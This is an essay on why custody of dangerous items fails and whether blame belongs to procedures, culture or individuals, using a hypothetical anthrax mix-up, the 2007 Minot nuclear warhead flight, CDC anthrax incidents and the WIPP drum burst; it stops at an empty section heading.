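# Procedures, culture and individuals as causes of accidents in the custody of dangerous weapons and technologies

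## What is custody of a dangerous capability?

Custody of a dangerous item is the responsibility for knowing where it is, what state it is in, and who may handle or use it. Armed forces have custody of warheads and missiles, and laboratories have custody of live pathogens. More recently, AI companies have gained custody of models that could do great harm. Custody fails when staff lose track of an item, release it, or use it by mistake. People then disagree about whether to blame the written procedures, the organisation's habits, or the person who made the mistake. Investigators looking at the same facts can reach different conclusions.

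Official definitions are a little narrower. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for controlling nuclear weapons, moving and transferring them, and granting access to them. This leaves out the item's condition, which matters a great deal because a live culture and a dead one look the same in a tube. Custody is also separate from permission to use the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) says that, within NATO, an American unit keeps custody of a weapon meant for an allied force until an order authorising its release arrives, and must account for the weapon even after that.

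### The working parts

In practice, custody consists of keeping an inventory, marking and storing items, requiring a signature for each transfer, screening people for access, enforcing a two-person rule, and assigning authority to use the capability or stop its use. An invented example shows how each can fail.

Suppose a university laboratory keeps two tubes of anthrax bacteria. One is alive. A researcher has killed the other with heat, and a public-health laboratory in another state wants the dead one to check a diagnostic test. The university posts the live one. (Anthrax is a "select agent", the American legal term for a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten people, animals or plants.)

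The inventory is the record of what exists and where. Federal rules in the eCFR require an entry for every select agent in long-term storage, with its strain, quantity, source and location, and the name of anyone who takes it out or puts it back. Material in a current experiment needs no such entry, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022), which gives 30 days as a rough boundary between current use and long-term storage. A tube in use may therefore be missing from the inventory. Even a full count of containers does not prove that nothing has left the building, because someone can grow more bacteria or copy a computer file.

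Marking should let a knowledgeable person see at a glance what a tube holds. The Federal Select Agent Program asks for a label that survives freezing and disinfectant and gives the agent's name, the date, and a clear indication of whether the agent is dead. If the label doesn't show whether the agent is dead, staff should presume that it is alive. This presumption doesn't protect them if the label is wrong. In the example, the ink has rubbed off both tubes, and a colleague rewrites the labels from memory and swaps them.

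The rules require storage in a locked freezer or something equally secure. The lock keeps out strangers, but it doesn't prevent mix-ups between similar tubes in the same rack. If the laboratory had kept live and dead material in separate freezers, the colleague could hardly have confused the two.

A transfer should move responsibility along with the object. Before anyone ships a live select agent, a federal agency must authorise the transfer. The recipient must then return a form within two business days, and must raise the alarm if the package is more than 48 hours late. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* counts a package as received only when the intended recipient takes possession of it, not when it reaches the building. Dead bacteria fall outside this system and travel with a certificate, signed by the lead scientist, that gives the method used to kill them. The scientist in the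 example signs the certificate in good faith, and its contents are true, but they describe the other tube.

Access screening determines who may get near the item. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies to work with select agents, and an approval lasts at most three years. The technician who opens the package was never screened, because her laboratory thinks it is receiving dead bacteria. The colleague who mixed up the labels was screened and passed. A records check can identify people who should not be near anthrax at all, but it does little to predict who will guess at a label when busy.

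The two-person rule comes from nuclear weapons work. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) says the rule aims to ensure that nobody acting alone can do something incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon. In missile silos the hardware helps to enforce it. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both. The Air Force also requires each member of the team to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop it. If the university used the rule for its shipments, a second researcher who read "killed" on a tube's label and signed would be relying on the same information as the first.

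The authority to use a dangerous capability and the authority to stop work on it usually belong to different people. Only the President may order the use of an American nuclear weapon, and coded locks on the weapons help enforce this. Far more people may stop work, and sometimes a rule requires them to. Under the Department of Defense manual, work on nuclear weapons outside a lightning-protected building must cease when lightning comes within 10 miles. If the warning equipment cannot show local conditions, crews must wait until 30 minutes after the last sign of lightning within five miles. A junior crew member therefore does not have to persuade a superior that the weather is too dangerous. The technician in the example has no such rule. On Friday evening she sees colonies growing on a plate that should be blank, does not know whether she may close the laboratory, cannot reach her supervisor,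 and leaves the plate until Monday.

### Procedure, culture or individual

A procedural explanation of this shipment is that the written steps allowed live and dead tubes to share a rack and didn't require anyone to test the tube itself before posting it. The scientist who signed the certificate could follow every instruction and still send out live anthrax. A cultural explanation is based on shared habits and priorities. Perhaps everyone in that laboratory rewrote labels from memory when they were busy, and nobody thought it was dangerous. An individual explanation is that the colleague guessed when she could have checked.

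One way to tell these causes apart is to compare the work as planned with the work as people actually did it, as the Department of Energy's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012), a handbook for investigators, recommends. If staff followed the plan and the accident happened anyway, the procedure is suspect. If everybody had drifted from the plan in the same way, the culture is suspect, and if only one person had, that person is. This is a rough guide at best, because people often depart from a plan that does not work, so the procedure may be at fault even when staff did not follow it. The psychologist James Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, cites a survey of the nuclear power industry that traced some 60 per cent of human performance problems to inadequate or unworkable procedures.

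The Department of Energy bases its review method on the premise that the organisational environment creates the conditions for major accidents, and that individual errors do not cause them. That may well be right for most cases, but an investigator who begins with this premise will tend to find organisational causes.

### Active failures, latent conditions and layers of defence

Reason explains how the levels combine by separating active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone at the point of action, with immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, builders, managers or maintenance staff left in place earlier, usually because they did not foresee every situation. The gaps that active failures open tend to close quickly, while a latent condition can lie dormant for years until an audit or accident reveals it. Rewriting the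 labels wrongly was an active failure. The shared rack, the poor ink and the missing test were latent conditions that were also present on days when nothing went wrong.

Reason pictures a well-defended system as a row of slices of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each slice is a layer of defence. Some layers are physical, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and containment walls, and others consist of rules, training and the operators themselves. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move, and harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. This is why accidents in such systems are rare, and why a single mistake seldom fully explains one. The layers also make the system more opaque. No one person understands all of it, so gaps can build up without anybody noticing.

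He goes further and argues that only culture could weaken all the layers, because they are spread throughout an organisation and only something equally widespread could reach them all. The anthrax example gives some reason to doubt this. One wrong label disabled the federal authorisation, the screening of the recipient and the second reader, because all three relied on it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail for one shared reason, and something narrower than a culture can produce one.

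Reason is more persuasive about the gaps that people already know about. He argues that even an excellent organisation will miss some gaps, and that it differs from others in how it deals with the ones it has found. Before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers knew they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office. The treasurer later said that there had always been something more pressing. If staff at the university had complained about the ink for two years, an account of the accident that mentioned only one muddled pair of labels would leave out a great deal.

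The Swiss cheese model doesn't specify how many slices a system has or what counts as a hole, so after an accident an investigator can draw a hole wherever an extra check might have helped. The model is useful for getting investigators to look beyond the last mistake in the chain, but much less useful for ranking what they find.

### Cause, prevention and blame

Someone who asks why an accident happened may want to explain it, find a change that would prevent the next one, or judge who deserves blame. Ordinary language doesn't clearly separate these aims. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko, in *Blame as Attention*, points out that "blame" covers both our reactions to people and plain statements of cause, as when a driver blames faulty brakes for a crash.

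The Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 shows that explaining harm, preventing it and blaming someone for it are different tasks. The legal scholar Andrew Simester, in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, observes that scientists can study the earthquake's mechanics to understand why buildings collapsed, and perhaps to work out which engineering changes would stop a repeat. Criminal law looks for causes in order to attribute responsibility to a person. The earthquake explains the collapse, but nobody can prevent an earthquake or sensibly blame one, so prevention has to focus on the buildings. People can be at fault, but not every time they cause harm. Carolina Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, notes that we all cause many things we could not possibly have foreseen. She also argues that a person can be responsible for something without having caused it.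 If she is right, managers who never touched the tube could still be responsible for an accident with it.

Reason gives a set of cases, building on the work of the safety consultant David Marx, in which the outcome stays fixed and the blame moves. A technician inspects an aircraft for cracks at night. He brings up a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, and still misses a crack. Another technician does not bother with the stand, walks underneath with a hand torch some two metres from the surface, and misses the same crack. A third also uses only a torch, but his stand is broken, there are no lights, the shift is short of people, and the aircraft is about to leave. The two men with torches did physically the same thing with the same result. Reason holds the one who cut a corner responsible, and for the other he puts most of the responsibility on the company. The remedies differ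 as well, since discipline might change the corner-cutter's behaviour and would do nothing to mend a broken stand. (A "just culture" is a policy that tries to draw this line in advance.)

Explanation, prevention and blame are also separate questions in the case of the anthrax shipment. It happened because the labels were muddled. The best prevention may be a step that played no part in the accident, such as trying to grow bacteria from a sample of every supposedly dead tube before it leaves the building. Whether the colleague deserves blame depends on whether she knew she was guessing and had a practical way to check. Dismissing her might be fair, but her replacement could still confuse two similar tubes in the same rack.

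### Why these settings are hard to learn from

Most trades learn about safety from frequent small accidents, but custodians of very dangerous things have few to learn from. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organisations, 8,902 people with approved access and 188 completed transfers. It received nine reports of losses, none of thefts and 273 of releases, a category that includes exposures of staff at work. None of the releases made anybody ill. That is a good record, but one such year cannot rule out a risk as high as one illness in 63 transfers. If each transfer carried the same independent risk *p* of making someone ill, the chance of a year without illness would be (1 − *p*)^188, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 1.6 per cent. The number of releases is more informative than the absence of illness, but it is also hard to interpret,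 since a rise could mean worse work or more honest reporting.

Years without an accident also change how people behave. Reason cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called safety a "dynamic non-event" because it takes constant effort to produce, but nothing visible happens when the effort succeeds. People then conclude that nothing is going on and that they can carry on as before.

Secrecy makes the shortage of evidence worse. Reason quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years before Chernobyl people did not tell each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, so nobody could learn from them. The Soviet state hid the accidents largely to reassure the public, but secrecy can have much better motives. The Department of Defense does not allow anyone with access to information on how to bypass a nuclear weapon's safeguards to join a two-person team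 with access to a nuclear weapon. This is a sensible precaution against sabotage, but it also keeps the most detailed knowledge of the weapon's weak points from the people who handle it every day.

Some failures cannot be undone, such as a nuclear explosion or the release of a pathogen that has begun to spread from person to person. The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. Since nobody can refine a custody system by letting it fail in these ways, investigators rely heavily on near misses, especially the few they have been able to reconstruct in detail, such as the 2007 flight on which an American bomber crew unknowingly carried six nuclear warheads.

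## How did six nuclear warheads leave Minot unnoticed?

On the morning of 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber took off from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota with twelve cruise missiles under its wings and flew some 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring this type of missile. Six of the twelve carried nuclear warheads, though everyone involved thought they all carried dummy payloads. Nobody had authorised the warheads to leave Minot, and nobody there noticed they were gone. An airman at Barksdale found them about 35 hours after they had left their shelter.

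Two investigations agree on most of the events of those two days but put the cause at different levels. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007), Major General Douglas Raaberg blamed a breakdown in "training, discipline, supervision and leadership" at the two bases. The other investigation was by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense. In *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the task force, led by retired general Larry Welch, blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons throughout the department.

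### How the wrong missiles got onto the list

The missiles travelled in packages of six, each on a single pylon that ground crews could attach under a bomber's wing. Before a flight, maintenance staff at Minot replaced the warheads in the missiles on two pylons with dummy payloads. The Air Force called these flights "tactical ferry" missions. Moving the missiles by air rather than by ground would take 8 months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million.

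The original plan for 30 August named two pylons, G2203 and G2377. In mid-August someone in the maintenance section, probably its senior sergeant, replaced G2203 with G2358 in the plan. The Defense Science Board explains that the missiles on G2358 had parts closer to their expiry dates. Maintenance staff prepared G2358 for the flight, and G2203 stayed in its shelter with six warheads.

The munitions squadron had a printed weekly schedule, which its officers signed, and a set of slides, which a very junior airman prepared for meetings. The schedulers entered the swap in a detailed list of jobs but didn't change the slides. According to Raaberg, everyone in the squadron, including the commander, ignored the printed schedule and worked from the slides. Section heads came to meetings with blank notebooks. On 23 August they rushed through the last meeting of the week because of a planned power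 cut, and the slides for the following week still showed G2203. Someone at the meeting wrote the number down and later copied it onto a whiteboard in the weapons-handling office.

Raaberg contradicts himself about the printed schedule. In one passage it lists the correct pylon, G2358, but in another, the schedule approved for the week of the flight by the commander of the wing, the base's main flying unit, lists G2203. This affects how much blame the handling team deserves, because in the second version the team collected the pylon that the official schedule listed.

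The people most likely to catch the mistake were absent. An experienced production superintendent knew which pylons were ready, but he was about to retire and had stopped going to the meetings. He had told his superiors that he doubted his replacement could do the job, but they had not found anyone better. Another new supervisor went on leave on 27 August, and the stand-in had missed the previous week's meeting.

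### Twenty-two minutes in the shelter

On the morning of 29 August, a handling team collected G2377, which had a paper sign on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE". At 8:49 the team opened a second shelter, which held G2203 and four other pylons. G2203 had no signs.

The first people into a shelter had to inspect every missile before anyone did anything else. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one with a dummy, so the inspector had to shine a torch through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. If each pylon carried the usual six missiles, the team had 30 labels to read. The Defense Science Board estimated that the inspection would take about 45 minutes, but according to the security log, G2203 left the shelter after 22 minutes.

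Witnesses disagreed about what happened in those 22 minutes. One sergeant told Raaberg that he had inspected the other four pylons and left G2203 to two colleagues. One of the two, who was new to the job, denied this and thought his role was to open the doors. Another member of the team saw nobody with a torch at G2203, asked whether it was "good to go", and was told that it was. The driver who towed the first pylon admitted that he had skipped his own check because he was sure, correctly, that its missiles were dummies.

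The mistake nearly came to light while the team was still at the shelters. The head of the maintenance bay, where staff remove the warheads, told the assistant head of weapons handling by phone that G2203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He said he would get back to her. G2203 wasn't on the schedule he checked on a shared drive, but when he called the team, a colleague told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. He found G2203 on the whiteboard and on another schedule, and let the move go ahead without calling the head of the maintenance bay back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped it. The assistant head's check failed because the whiteboard and the second schedule contained the same mistake, and he didn't go back to the person who had independent knowledge.

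The munitions control room also had to approve the move. Its database listed pylon G2203 as carrying warheads, but the controller gave permission without checking it. He said that controllers did not normally check the database when weapons moved, and that he had not been trained to. His supervisor confirmed that he had never trained the controllers to do this. Raaberg contradicts himself here too, since he later writes that the control room's staff had learned to use the database. The database still showed the warheads on G2203 after the pylon had reached Louisiana.

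A load crew attached both pylons to the bomber and confirmed that every missile was set to "safe". The crew's manuals did not require them to check what was inside the missiles. The bomber then stood on the flight line overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, as Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell conceded at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) hearing.

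### The flight and the discovery

A crew from Barksdale arrived the next morning to fly the bomber home. Its radar navigator had to check the payloads of all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon, where the payloads were dummies. The navigator told Raaberg that crews were trained only to make a spot check. Some leaders at Barksdale thought the squadron had slipped into this habit. Most of the witnesses Raaberg asked said that even a spot check should cover both pylons.

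The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency it could have dropped them without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Darnell put the probability that an aircraft accident would release plutonium from this type of warhead at "very small, albeit not zero".

The bomber then stood at Barksdale for about nine hours without a special guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017). In the evening, five munitions airmen came to unload it. One of them shone a torch through the window of a missile on the left-hand pylon and saw that it held a warhead. The five secured the area as best they could until guards arrived.

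These airmen also expected dummies, so they had the same excuse for skipping the check as the people at Minot. They checked anyway and found the warheads. The false belief about the payload therefore can't fully explain what went wrong at Minot.

At the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton said that the weapons had never left the custody of airmen. That was true of physical possession, but the airmen did not know they had nuclear weapons, so they could not guard them as such or decide sensibly what to do with them in an emergency.

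### The case against individuals

Raaberg's instructions led him to focus on who was responsible. The head of Air Combat Command, which ran the bomber force, appointed him on 31 August to investigate an allegation that the wing at Minot had permitted an unauthorised transfer. He had to report the facts and root causes and "assign reasonable accountability". He interviewed more than 70 witnesses and organised his evidence so that commanders could use it when considering disciplinary action. He concluded that the failure had occurred "at the wing level and below", and that the maintenance staff at Minot and the aircrew from Barksdale were clearly at fault.

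He had good evidence against some of them. The assistant head of weapons handling received a specific, correct warning and did not follow it up with the person who gave it. One sergeant on the handling team already had two letters of reprimand, one for failing to follow a checklist. In June a two-person handling crew had failed a surprise test of this inspection, and a sergeant from that crew was doing the same job on 29 August. The head of the maintenance bay and the unloading team at Barksdale did their jobs properly, although they worked in the same Air Force with the same neglected nuclear mission.

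But much of Raaberg's evidence goes against a purely individual explanation. The load crew could follow its manuals perfectly and still attach six live warheads to a bomber. The controller and his supervisor both said that nobody had taught controllers to make the check that Raaberg faulted them for missing. The nuclear part of initial training for B-52 crews had shrunk to a three-hour computer course and a simulator session. Nobody on the crew that flew the warheads had ever touched a real missile of this kind. The pilot lacked a nuclear qualification that the order for the flights required. Barksdale had also assigned the smallest permissible crew, so two qualified navigators could not inspect the weapons.

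Supervision in the squadron was also poor. The head of one section routinely berated his staff, who felt they could not go to him for help. Another supervisor had tried to remove several weak sergeants, but senior enlisted staff blocked all but two of the removals.

At the Senate hearing, Raaberg estimated that about 25 people had failed in their duties. About 10 had skipped steps in handling or checking the missiles, and another 10 to 15 had made scheduling mistakes. When so many people in different sections fail over the same shipment, it is reasonable to look for a common cause.

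Newton's press briefing shows that attributing an accident to individuals can explain little. Reporters repeatedly asked him why the airmen had skipped the checks, and one asked whether they had been too busy or had thought the checks unimportant. He answered that they had lacked attention to detail, which adds little to the fact that they skipped the checks. He also described the procedures as "proven to be sound" and the transfer as an isolated incident, although he had just told reporters that adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases.

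Raaberg also thought that the Air Force had valid procedures, but he recommended changing many of them. He wanted separate shelters for live and dummy payloads where possible, one standard placard that staff could not easily remove, and checklists that told crews precisely how to verify each item. He also wanted radiation checks on every missile leaving the storage area and payload inspections by load crews. Some of these may be extra precautions after an embarrassing mistake, but the inspections by load crews fill a gap that existed on 29 August.

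### The case for a decade of decline

The Pentagon's acquisition chief and the head of Strategic Command gave Welch's task force a different assignment, which was to find "root and systemic causes". At the hearing, Welch described three levels of cause. The most immediate was the failure to maintain and follow sound procedures. Underlying that failure was a steep fall in the number of senior officials who worked on nuclear weapons every day. The third was a widespread belief among the people who handled the weapons that the country's leaders no longer valued their work.

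The Defense Science Board found that crews had changed the procedures in practice to save time. Handlers routinely connected the tow vehicle during the inspection, although they were supposed to finish the inspection first. When everyday work gradually departs from the written rules like this, it is called practical drift. Staff had once marked dummy missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 they used a sheet of paper, and the task force could find no written directive specifying the markings.

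The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group that received a bomber weapon to check its serial number and sign for it, though it kept this rule for the warheads on its land-based ballistic missiles. It reasoned that bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises. That was no longer true once bombers began to fly cruise missiles to another state, but the Air Force did not restore the rule.

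Another weakness was the wording of the checklists, which told handlers and aircrews to "verify which payload is installed". Some people the task force interviewed did not think this required a physical check. Someone who read "verify" this way could check only the schedule. On 29 August the working schedule was wrong, so this check would have confirmed the mistake.

By the task force's count, four groups had to verify the payload between the shelter and take-off. Their checks were not independent, because everyone started from the belief that the warheads were dummies and each group could assume that the one before it had looked. This was a common-cause failure, like the wrong label in the anthrax example. If each group missed a live warhead one time in ten and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 shipments.

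The task force also examined the organisation above the bases. In 1992 the Air Force had abolished Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles throughout the Cold War, and divided its forces among three commands with other priorities. Generals in many headquarters had once worked full-time on nuclear weapons, but by 2007 the most senior person doing so was a colonel. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. An experienced pilot told the task force that the nuclear mission was "all about procedures", whereas the conventional mission was about results.

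Several groups had described this decline before 2007, although hindsight may make it look more obvious than it was. In 1995 the task force's forerunner warned that reduced attention from senior leaders would show in the attitudes of commanders and crews as people with Cold War experience left. Other panels raised similar concerns in 1998 and 2006, but the department carried out very few of their recommendations with lasting effect. These warnings were too general to predict a mix-up between two pylons, but they show that Welch's group did not invent the decline to explain the accident.

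The decline does less to explain why the checks failed where they did. It affected both bases, yet handlers at one used a torch and handlers at the other apparently did not. Raaberg explains this better. He judged that Barksdale had strong maintenance scheduling and badly prepared aircrews, and that Minot had the reverse. In his view, Barksdale's schedulers would have caught the swapped pylon, and a Minot aircrew would have found the warheads. This flight combined Minot's schedulers with a Barksdale aircrew. Nobody can test his claim about what the other crews would have done, but it fits the differences he found in their training.

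### Where the investigations conflict

Raaberg and the task force did not even agree on which checks the rules required.

| Step | Raaberg | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers inspect every payload on opening the shelter | Required | Required |
| Tow crew verifies the payload before connecting the trailer | Required | Required |
| Control room looks up the pylon in its database | Required | Not among the listed checks |
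| Crew chief verifies the payload at the aircraft | No mention in the declassified text | Required |
| Load crew verifies the payload | Not required | Not among the listed checks |
| Aircrew verifies the payload of every missile | Required | Required |

The task force based its list on written directives and talks with leaders of the bomber wings, and it cautioned that individual teams might routinely do something else. Even so, two groups of senior officers with time and full access produced different lists of the safeguards on a nuclear weapon, so it is not surprising that some of the crews were confused.

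They also disagreed about the inspection record. Raaberg reviewed 12 major inspections at each base since 1996. Minot had failed one of its nuclear safety and security inspections, in 2003, and passed the others. He saw isolated problems but no trend that pointed towards the transfer, except for a "sliver" of one in the surprise test that the handling crew had failed in June. The Defense Science Board faulted the inspections as too narrow to detect how procedures had changed. For example, an inspection of a wing's readiness for nuclear war sometimes required the wing to prepare only one aircraft.

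A third review, which Major General Polly Peyer led for the Air Force, found another weakness, this time in inspections. Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee that inspectors scheduled some visits as much as 18 months ahead, so commanders could put forward their best people and equipment. Peyer's team asked unit leaders whether inspection results reflected what their units could do, and the answers split almost evenly. Barksdale's record also suggests that grades were a poor guide to a unit's abilities. The base failed an inspection in 2005, partly over weapons loading and control of entry to its shelters, but its munitions staff found the warheads two years later.

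So Raaberg may well have been right that the reports showed no trend, but this is weak evidence that the work was sound. Minot got good marks in most of its scheduled inspections, but the surprise test in June found the problem.

In a statement for the hearing, Senator John Warner observed that Raaberg had described both an isolated incident involving a few airmen and a long-term decline in discipline. These conclusions seemed at odds, and Warner expected the witnesses to reconcile them. In their written statement, the Air Force's generals said that a breakdown among a "small group" of airmen had fostered an environment that eroded strict adherence to procedures. A few lines later, they listed the declining focus on the nuclear mission as another root cause. Welch would have put the environment first and the airmen's conduct second. The generals never explained how the two were related.

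The investigators' instructions strongly influenced where they stopped tracing causes. Raaberg had to test an allegation against a named wing and assign accountability, so he concentrated on people whom a commander could discipline. The task force had to find systemic causes, and it found them in the structure of the department. The investigators' backgrounds may also have inclined them towards their explanations, though that doesn't make their findings wrong. Raaberg was the director of operations at Air Combat Command, which had ordered the ferry flights. Welch had once led Strategic Air Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008), and his task force blamed part of the decline on that command's abolition.

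Raaberg and Welch agreed more on remedies than on causes. Both wanted live and dummy payloads kept in separate shelters and a signed document whenever a weapon changed hands. A commander could have adopted these measures without deciding which of them was right about the cause.

### Taiwan and the dismissals

The Air Force responded first by relieving commanders at the two bases. It removed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron shortly after the flight and, in October, the three colonels who commanded Minot's wing, Minot's maintenance group and Barksdale's operations group. By February 2008 it had removed seven leaders, taken action against 13 people under military law and temporarily barred 90 from nuclear duties. Minot's wing lost its certification for nuclear missions and regained it in March 2008.

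Minot's wing commander and maintenance commander had held their posts only since June 2007, and Raaberg had found nothing remarkable in their leadership. The habits that produced this transfer were almost certainly older than three months, and dismissing the two commanders did not explain how those habits arose. The Air Force can still reasonably hold commanders responsible for whatever happens under them.

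After a second case, the blame reached much more senior people. *Top Air Force Leaders Resign Following Nuclear Component Mishandling* (Miles, 2008) reports that in August 2006 the military had sent Taiwan four parts from the nose cones of ballistic missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it was meant to receive. The parts arm and fuze nuclear warheads but contain no explosives or nuclear material. In March 2008 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate.

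Gates presented the findings at the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008). The Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles military supplies, had relied entirely on the ordinary supply system to track the parts. That system was built to move large quantities of mostly cheap goods and could tolerate some mistakes. Staff had not always followed even its rules. Donald concluded that the Minot transfer and the Taiwan shipment had a "common origin" in the gradual erosion of nuclear standards and in poor oversight by the Air Force's leaders.

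Gates said that the second incident, the Taiwan shipment, had convinced him of serious systemic problems. It made the phrase "isolated incident" harder to defend, though it doesn't fit Welch's account perfectly. The Defense Science Board had praised the ballistic missile force a few months earlier as tightly focused on its mission, whereas Gates described the shipment as a symptom of declining standards in that force. The Defense Logistics Agency, which was not part of the Air Force, also shared the blame.

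On 5 June 2008 Gates announced that he had accepted the resignations of the Air Force's two leaders, Secretary Michael Wynne and the chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley. Donald had identified a substantial number of generals and colonels for possible discipline. Gates argued that punishing them might help with the immediate problems but would not deal with the broader ones. He still held individuals responsible, but he chose those with authority over the whole organisation. Another 15 officers, six of them generals, were later disciplined over the Taiwan shipment, according to Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst.

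*The Gates Case*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, observed that a service's civilian and military heads had never before been removed together. The magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, disputed part of Gates's reasoning. Gates had said that the leaders paid more attention to the problem only after two incidents. The magazine replied that they had taken significant action after Minot, months before the Taiwan shipment came to light. That is fair, since Wynne and Moseley had commissioned Peyer's review by October 2007, but it doesn't answer Gates's wider complaint that they had let standards slip in the first place.

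To address what had gone wrong at Minot, the Air Force banned the storage of nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure and restored nuclear training at the B-52 weapons school. After a further review led by James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, it made a larger change by creating Air Force Global Strike Command, which began operations in August 2009 and took over the ballistic missiles and nuclear bombers from the two commands that had held them. Welch's task force had considered a more modest merger that would have put all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one subordinate headquarters, but rejected it because a major reorganisation might delay more urgent corrections. The new command gave the nuclear mission the dedicated senior leadership that the task force had found missing, though a cheating scandal broke out among its missile officers a few years later.

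## When are procedures at fault?

The general who investigated the Minot flight thought the Air Force's procedures were valid but recommended changing many of them. He could hold both views because procedures can be at fault in several ways. There may be no procedure for the job, or there may be one that causes harm when followed. Some procedures are ambiguous, so two careful people can follow the same one and do different things. Others are sound, but people no longer follow them in everyday work. The remedy depends on the fault. Writing a new rule will fill a gap, for example, but it won't help when everyone ignores a good rule.

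### No procedure: anthrax at the CDC

In June 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved anthrax samples out of a high-security laboratory in Atlanta without making sure that the bacteria were dead. They wanted to test whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than the usual methods. This work took place in lower-security laboratories, so the bacteria had to be killed first.

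CDC (2014) reconstructed the events in an internal review. The laboratory's supervisor borrowed a method from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, bacteria that do not form spores. Anthrax bacteria form spores that can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells. A fairly new scientist applied the method to eight dangerous species, including anthrax. The scientist treated each sample with acid for ten minutes, spread a little of it on a plate of nutrients, and saw no growth after 24 hours. Over the following week the scientist took the rest of the samples to the lower-security laboratories.

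A colleague discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator for seven more days. On 13 June the colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. The CDC accepted that nobody would have discovered the incident if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned. Nobody fell ill, and the danger was probably very small, because the samples that left the laboratory had soaked in chemicals for 24 hours rather than ten minutes. When scientists later gave 50,000 spores the longer treatment, only four colonies grew.

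The CDC judged that the main cause was the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior scientists. The laboratory had no written procedure for killing anthrax in this kind of work, and the laboratories that received the samples had no rule requiring proof that the bacteria were dead. After sending out DNA samples in 2006 that turned out to contain live anthrax, the laboratory had introduced new checks, but these were too narrow because they covered only DNA. The scientist knew that colleagues filtered DNA samples before moving them, but the borrowed method had no filtering step, so the scientist assumed that protein samples didn't need one.

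Filtering would probably have prevented the incident. The scientist filtered half of each sample, but only to see whether filtering changed the machine's readings, and the anthrax grew from an unfiltered half.

In June the CDC said that staff had not followed safety protocols, according to *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. By July the CDC mainly blamed the lack of a protocol. Individuals had still made mistakes. The supervisor asked for virulent strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, although the machine could not tell strains of one species apart. Neither the supervisor nor the scientist knew of two published papers whose methods for anthrax included filtering. But a senior reviewer with a written plan to read could have caught both errors, which is a good reason to rank the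 missing plan first among the causes.

The two kinds of fault are harder to separate in another CDC incident from the same year, when staff contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The CDC blamed both a scientist's failure to follow established best practice and the lack of an approved protocol for the team's work. A best practice that nobody has written down for the team is hard to enforce, even though it is easy to cite after an accident.

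### A wrong procedure: the waste drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository deep in the salt beds of New Mexico, where the Department of Energy buries radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work. On 14 February 2014, a drum burst there and released radioactive material. The release contaminated 21 people at a low level, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team*. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, found no public health concern.

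The drum had come from Los Alamos National Laboratory and contained nitrate salts, which feed combustion. Before sealing such a drum, staff have to soak up any liquid with an absorbent that will not react with the nitrates, such as clay. The written procedure at Los Alamos specified an organic absorbent when it should have specified an inorganic one. Staff used a wheat-based cat litter, and the mixture slowly heated until the drum failed.

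Following the instruction helped cause this accident. A packer who ignored it and used clay would have made the drum safer. Retraining the packers to follow instructions more closely would not have helped, and an inspector checking their work against the written steps would have passed it. The fault lay with the people who wrote the instruction and those who approved it without asking or listening to a chemist.

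### Dugway and its two investigations

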